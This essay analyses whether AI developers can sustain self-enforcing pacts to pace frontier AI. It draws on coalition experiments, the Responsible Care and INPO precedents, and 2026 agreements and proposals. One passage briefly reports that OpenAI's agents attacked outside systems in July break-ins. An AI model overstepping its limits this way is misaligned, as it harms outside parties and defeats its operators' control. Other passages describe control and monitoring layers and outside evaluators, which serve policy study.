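In Barrett's all-or-nothing model, pacts get smaller as cooperation becomes more valuable. Burger and Kolstad (2009) found the opposite in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*. In their experiment, each of ten players could keep tokens worth 1 apiece or give them all to the group. Each token given was worth 0.3 to every player in some sessions and 0.6 in others. Coalitions were larger at the higher return, even though a coalition needs only two members to gain by contributing at that return, compared with four at the lower one.

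This is encouraging for developers if safety work is very valuable. But according to Burger and Kolstad's 2008 draft, coalition membership fell in the early rounds, was fairly steady for a while, then fell again as the last of the 20 rounds approached. At the lower return, the average coalition was also slightly too small to profit from contributing. Across all sessions, allowing coalitions raised contributions only from 41% to 48% of tokens.

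### People refuse pacts that others can escape

The strongest evidence against the limit of three comes from *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009). Students in Amsterdam played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each round, they said whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute everything they had. The volunteers then learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to go ahead. A single "no" cancelled the arrangement.

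At the low return, the volunteers formed an organisation in 43% of rounds, and 83% of those organisations included all four players. At the high return, they formed one in about 60% of rounds, and 68% of those included everyone. Full membership became more common as the players gained experience.

Players often voted down smaller organisations that would have made them money. When three of the four players volunteered at the high return, each volunteer would get about 38 points by going ahead, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, while the player who stayed out would get 59. These groups went ahead only 37% of the time, compared with 91% when all four volunteered.

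In the dispute over minimum participation clauses, Barrett doubted that four developers would really abandon a pact because a fifth refused to join. But when the students faced a similar choice, most groups gave up.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal payoffs. Another possible reason is that the same four people played together for 20 rounds, so rejecting a small organisation now might bring the fourth player in later, which is Chander's argument for waiting. The difference matters for companies, because a board may care less than a student does about a rival's undeserved gain but can still understand holding out for a better deal. Under either explanation, groups that insist on everyone joining often end up with no organisation.

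In *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2016) argue that the organisations were also large because Kosfeld's players joined before they knew what the group would decide, so they didn't know what they would earn. In McEvoy and Stranlund's experiment, members' aims were fixed in advance and players decided in turn whether to join. Profitable coalitions formed less often when free riders had a bigger advantage over members. This supports the idea that people block unfair pacts, but here the blocking led to fewer coalitions.

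Requiring more members didn't help either. McEvoy and Stranlund cite older experiments in which groups of seven succeeded less often when they needed five contributors than when they needed three. A safety pact that requires many members could likewise be more likely to fail.

In all of these experiments, the computer held members to their commitments, so the results show whether people will join a pact but not whether they will comply. This seriously limits them as evidence about self-enforcing pacts. The coalitions also lasted only one round each, so nobody had to keep a promise for years while a rival gained ground. The students earned about €12 to €24 on average and had 10 or 20 chances to learn from their mistakes, whereas developers may get only one or two attempts at a serious pacing pact. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of this research, lists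 the lack of opportunities to learn among the main barriers to cooperation.

### Known and unknown thresholds

The earlier argument about cliffs was that cooperation is easy when the danger point is known and hard when it is uncertain. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, everyone lost a further sum. The students made non-binding proposals and pledges, then chose once how many chips to buy.

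| What the students knew | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips bought | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 150 chips needed, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| Between 100 and 200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

The incentives differ as they did in the earlier examples. A student who skips one expensive chip saves €1. If the group would otherwise buy exactly the 150 chips it needs, skipping one costs the student €15. If the threshold is uncertain and the group's total is between 100 and 200, skipping one costs the student only about €0.20 on average, and the group about €2.

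Even when groups knew the threshold, one person could make them fail. In both groups that failed in the first row, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. A pact of five developers would have fewer members who might break their promise, but each would account for a larger share of the total.

Uncertainty about the threshold has to be very small before it stops mattering. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) repeated the game with narrower ranges. Four of ten groups avoided disaster when the threshold was between 145 and 155, but none did when it was between 140 and 160, a margin of only about 7% either side of the midpoint.

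A warning partway through may help more. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six contributed over ten rounds. Nine of ten groups raised $120 when they knew that this was the threshold, and three of ten did when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Seven of ten did when they started with that wide range but learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132.

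With so few groups, the improvement from three to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the warned groups raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe. A vaguer warning, that the threshold was between $84 and $156, made almost no difference. Tests for dangerous capabilities would therefore have to be precise to sustain a pacing pact, but developers might be able to sign it before the tests exist.

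### Responsible Care

In October 1989, the American chemical industry's main trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. Each company's reputation therefore depended on its rivals' behaviour, as AI developers' reputations might after a serious accident.

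The association made the programme a condition of membership, so about 180 companies took part. They agreed to six codes with over 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes required companies to have programmes for reducing pollution but didn't say by how much. Companies graded their own progress, and nobody outside had to check. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had expelled no one for falling short, partly because of antitrust law.

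King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. In one of their two analyses, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. In the other, which better accounted for differences between the two groups, membership had no significant effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised the data behind that second result and ran a larger test on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They compared members' plants with similar plants owned by other companies and found no reduction in pollution per employee. In some estimates, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, rose by 7% to 9% relative to the other plants, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's average improvement.

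The programme might have had benefits that these studies didn't measure, such as fewer accidents, and it also changed. A defender quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said that the programme had replaced its old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. The original version is still a warning for developers, because a company with a poor record could join, adopt the language of the codes and look much like a company with a good one.

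### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry built a stricter system. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the utilities that operated reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. They feared that another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant. For this reason, Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

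Teams of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities visit each plant roughly every two years. They watch operators at work, inspect equipment and records, and grade the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which helps staff be frank, but chief executives hear about one another's results in private. A poor grade raises insurance premiums and embarrasses the executive in front of peers whose plants are also at risk.

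INPO relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own assessment to the NRC, which then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO could therefore put pressure on a stubborn utility without having to punish it itself. Rees also considers the regulator's power an important reason peer pressure worked. A pact that relies on such a regulator isn't self-enforcing in the strict sense, even if its members do most of the enforcing.

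INPO also had an easier task than a developers' pact would. In its early decades, most utilities sold power in separate regions, so engineers who inspected another company's plant were rarely helping or spying on a competitor. AI developers could hardly let rivals' engineers watch their unreleased models, so their evaluators would need to be independent. INPO also never asked members to hold back their product for one another's sake. It is a good precedent for joint work on security and safe operation, but a weak one for pacing.

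It is also hard to say how much of the industry's later safety record is due to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to adopt such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The NRC was tightening its own rules in the same years.

Selection bias affects both cases. Researchers study pacts that lasted long enough to leave a record, so pacts probably look more durable than they are. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that such codes arose only in industries that people saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Companies in those industries had an unusually strong reason to act together, or to appear to.

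### Why do real treaties have so many members?

Responsible Care had about 180 members, and INPO includes every American nuclear operator. Nearly every country belongs to the main climate and ozone treaties. A theory that predicts three members seems to have failed badly.

The usual reply is that many agreements require little more than their members would have done anyway. In the base model, a pact requiring an effort of 1 from all ten developers would change nothing. If they all promised 1.5, none would benefit from leaving, but the pact would achieve only 11% of the possible gain. An ambitious pact among three developers would achieve 12%.

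Responsible Care fits this description, at least for pollution. So does the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which countries agreed to keep warming below 2°C. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the emission cuts the countries then pledged virtually guaranteed they would miss the target. Among the Magdeburg students, larger coalitions similarly chose less demanding terms.

But if economists call every large agreement shallow, no treaty could ever count against the theory. They have to estimate what members would have done without the agreement, as the studies of Responsible Care tried to do. Some demanding agreements did attract everyone who mattered. The best examples, the fur seal treaty and the Montreal Protocol, used payments and trade restrictions that the basic theory leaves out, so they are better evidence that such tools can work than that pacts don't need them.

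The same test should apply to developers. We learn little from the number of companies that sign a safety pact until someone can show what they do differently because of it. There are so few frontier developers that there may be no similar company outside the pact to compare them with. The best evidence may therefore be a sacrifice that a signatory would clearly not have made alone.

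## What have AI developers agreed so far?

By that test, developers have agreed to very little. They have made several joint promises since 2023. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each put off work on their most capable models, but they acted separately and no pact required them to.

Five arrangements come closest to a pact.

| Arrangement | Members | Duties | Who checks | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
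| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework and hold back any model too dangerous to make safe | Mostly each company itself | Embarrassment |
| Frontier Model Forum information sharing, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | The members | Loss of the others' information |
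| Cross-evaluation, summer 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Test each other's public models and publish the results | Each other and the public | None, since it was a single exercise |
| Joint safety work, reported September 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Four layers of control and regular meetings | An outside auditor at each company | Embarrassment, and perhaps the president's displeasure |

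### Promises before 2026

In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter to ask developers to stop training larger models for six months. No leading developer announced such a pause. Amodei now argues that slowing down made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

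That July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in 2025 the members signed their information-sharing agreement, which doesn't restrict what they build. A member that reports a new way around a model's safeguards gives up little and can expect similar warnings in return.

The Seoul commitments were more demanding on paper. The signatories, which included xAI (now SpaceXAI) and China's Zhipu, promised to define an intolerable level of severe risk and not to develop or deploy any model they couldn't keep below it. But each company sets its own level and judges whether a model has reached it. The companies also promised to publish their frameworks by February 2025, and several missed the deadline. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it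 published details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

The cross-evaluation involved only two companies but required more trust. OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could run its own safety tests, and both published what they found. Neither company had to delay anything. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to its models, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow safety testing.

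### The calls for a slowdown

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. This is a minimum participation clause that doesn't specify how many labs or countries must take part. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. That week, OpenAI instead wanted democratic governments to set the rules and didn't want any one lab to decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

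In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. They work for rival companies and agree about the problem, but the statement doesn't commit their employers to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

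Amodei's September essay set out three steps, starting with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

For that last step, he ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. One modest measure is already in place, according to Amodei, who credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting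 incidents.

His rivals replied within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Beyond these statements of support, Altman committed to matching Anthropic on evaluators. Berkowitz observed that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" means.

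A few days later, Lehane disclosed that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He compared the work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). This could be the deepest cooperation so far, but the companies don't appear to have published its terms.

### The White House Accord

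On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The six leaders were Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

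- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text allows for the measures to become law later, but for now it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

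All four layers concern how carefully a company develops its models, and none limits how fast it develops them. Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* that Huang had disagreed with Amodei's call for pacing, but Huang could still sign the Accord without contradicting himself.

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't be attributed to the Accord, because both companies had promised them earlier that month. It would be better evidence, though still only some, that signing had changed a company's behaviour if Google, Meta or SpaceXAI admitted an outside auditor with real access.

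### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay and a proposal from OpenAI appeared on the same day. Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five parts. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. No company could train or deploy a model past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

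In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers themselves agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. But Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit lies or how a developer would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

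A government would enforce Amodei's law through regulation, whereas OpenAI's shared limits could be a self-enforcing pact if developers agreed on them without a government. Kaplan's reply about perplexity means that two leading rivals are now debating a common measure in public, though neither has promised to stop at a particular score.

### Has anyone slowed down at a cost?

Setting words aside leaves a much shorter record.

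| Company | Statement of support | Commitment | Conduct by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei calls for pacing | Evaluators, a 14-day wait, the Accord | Evaluators at work, a training delay, a pause in releases |
| OpenAI | Altman agrees and proposes shared limits | Evaluators, the Accord | Outside groups with limited access, a pause in training |
| Google | Hassabis calls the direction correct | The Accord | Joint safety work, by OpenAI's account |
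| SpaceXAI | Musk says Amodei is right | The Accord | No slowdown announced |
| Meta | Its chief AI scientist signs the employee statement | The Accord | No slowdown announced |

Anthropic has the strongest claim to have slowed down. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety-related work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse.

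Six weeks is about a fifth of the average American lead over Chinese models, so the delay isn't trivial. But only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started. It can also keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan pointed out the same gap in OpenAI's measure. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking its word.

Investors don't seem to have treated the delay as a loss either. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November in the largest public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. If they do reward restraint, Anthropic gave up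 less than it seems to have, and other listed companies would find it easier to delay training too.

OpenAI says it paused training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. This is presumably the pause that followed July's break-ins. If so, OpenAI had its own reasons to stop and find out why its agents had attacked outside systems, and the pause is weaker evidence of what it would give up for everyone's benefit. Altman also postponed the company's public offering, citing safety work, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay didn't mean giving up on raising money.

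### Broad and shallow, narrow and deep

The record broadly fits what Barrett's theory predicts. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, under which each company judges itself. Six signed an Accord that doesn't mention pace. Three are reportedly doing joint safety work, and two have tested each other's models. The only companies that slowed down did so on their own.

This supports the theory less than it seems to, because on the strictest count there are only three frontier developers, and all three are doing the joint work. A pact limited to three members, as the theory predicts, would therefore have the same members as a pact of the whole frontier. Telling the two explanations apart would require another developer to catch up. If SpaceXAI did and the pact still had three members, the limit would be a better explanation. It would also matter whether SpaceXAI had refused to join or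 the others had kept it out.

An even simpler explanation for the larger numbers of signatories is that governments convened the Seoul summit and the White House meeting, chose whom to invite, and had reason to want a long list of names and a text that nobody would refuse. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration that arranged the Accord also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Antitrust law may also have kept the companies' own agreements shallow.

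The solo slowdowns are consistent with the theory. In the base model, a developer acting alone still makes effort 1. In the version with rivalry, it doesn't slow down at all unless slowing also benefits it privately. If each unit of slowing brings it v in better security, easier recruitment or investors' goodwill, it slows by v. Anthropic's delay could be restraint of this kind, which needs no pact and won't lead to one unless something else changes.

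Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days, but the law it wants would make everyone wait roughly four to six times as long. In the base model, each of five developers does five times as much in a full pact as it does alone. The close match is a coincidence, but the theory does predict that a company will favor more restraint under a joint rule if it values restraint more when its rivals share it.

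### Pressure, money or conviction?

Political pressure explains the timing of the September statements well. They came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators had learned that voters wanted action on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. But the White House pushed the other way, since Trump had dismissed warnings of existential danger as fabrications. A mild Accord is roughly what one would expect from companies under both pressures.

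Fear of regulation would explain some of the proposals better than others. A company that wanted to avoid binding rules would be happy with the Accord, but it would be unlikely to ask for testers who could block its training runs. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' existing liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him with approval on both points.

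The public offerings are harder to interpret. Anthropic went ahead with its own while warning prospective investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A reputation for caution may help sell shares, but a company mainly interested in its share price would take a risk by announcing a training delay 11 days after listing.

The employee statement seems to me the best evidence of sincere concern, because many signatories probably own shares in the companies they want to be able to slow down. But sincerity matters less to whether a pact holds than both sides of this argument assume. Every developer in the base model values safety but still prefers to let the others provide it. A pact could also hold among developers that cared only about profit, if leaving cost them enough.

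### The critics and the companies' replies

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls were either an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Anthropic's delay partly meets his challenge, because it came after the election and without a law. It doesn't rule out regulatory capture, since a company can accept a short delay and still hope for rules that suit it.

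Karpf (2026) makes that case in more detail in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would like the government to require its rivals to do what it already does. The November outline partly addresses this objection. It exempts small newcomers by covering only companies at or near the frontier, and the power to block training would apply to Anthropic as one of the leaders. But a rival that had spent less on safety would still have more catching up to do.

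Karpf's stronger point against self-policing is that evaluators invited by a company lack the government backing that lets bank supervisors do their job. The government puts supervisors in banks and can impose heavy fines. If evaluators earn far less than the engineers they work beside, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if the company's backers pay them equally well, they aren't independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

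The history of Responsible Care supports Karpf, since chemical companies that graded themselves did not pollute less. The Accord at least adds an outside auditor. METR has shown that an invited evaluator can publish unwelcome findings, but OpenAI's limits on Apollo Research show that a host can easily narrow an evaluator's work. Amodei now seems to accept much of Karpf's argument, because he wants the law to require evaluators and to license testers.

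Other critics think the companies are doing far too little. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's call for a coordinated pause was genuine. He said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, waiting 14 days after each would delay the loss of control by 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its rivals don't.

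Anthropic's reply, as in June, is that whoever kept going would take the lead. The base model can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose one of five developers raises its effort from 1 to 5 on its own. It loses 8, but the other four gain 4 each, so the group gains 8. If the other four respond by cutting their effort from 1 to 0 each, total effort doesn't change. The lone developer then loses 12, and the others gain only ½ each. Häggström's position is easier to defend in the first case and Anthropic's in the second. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much rivals would speed up, and a six-week delay at one company may be too short to show this.
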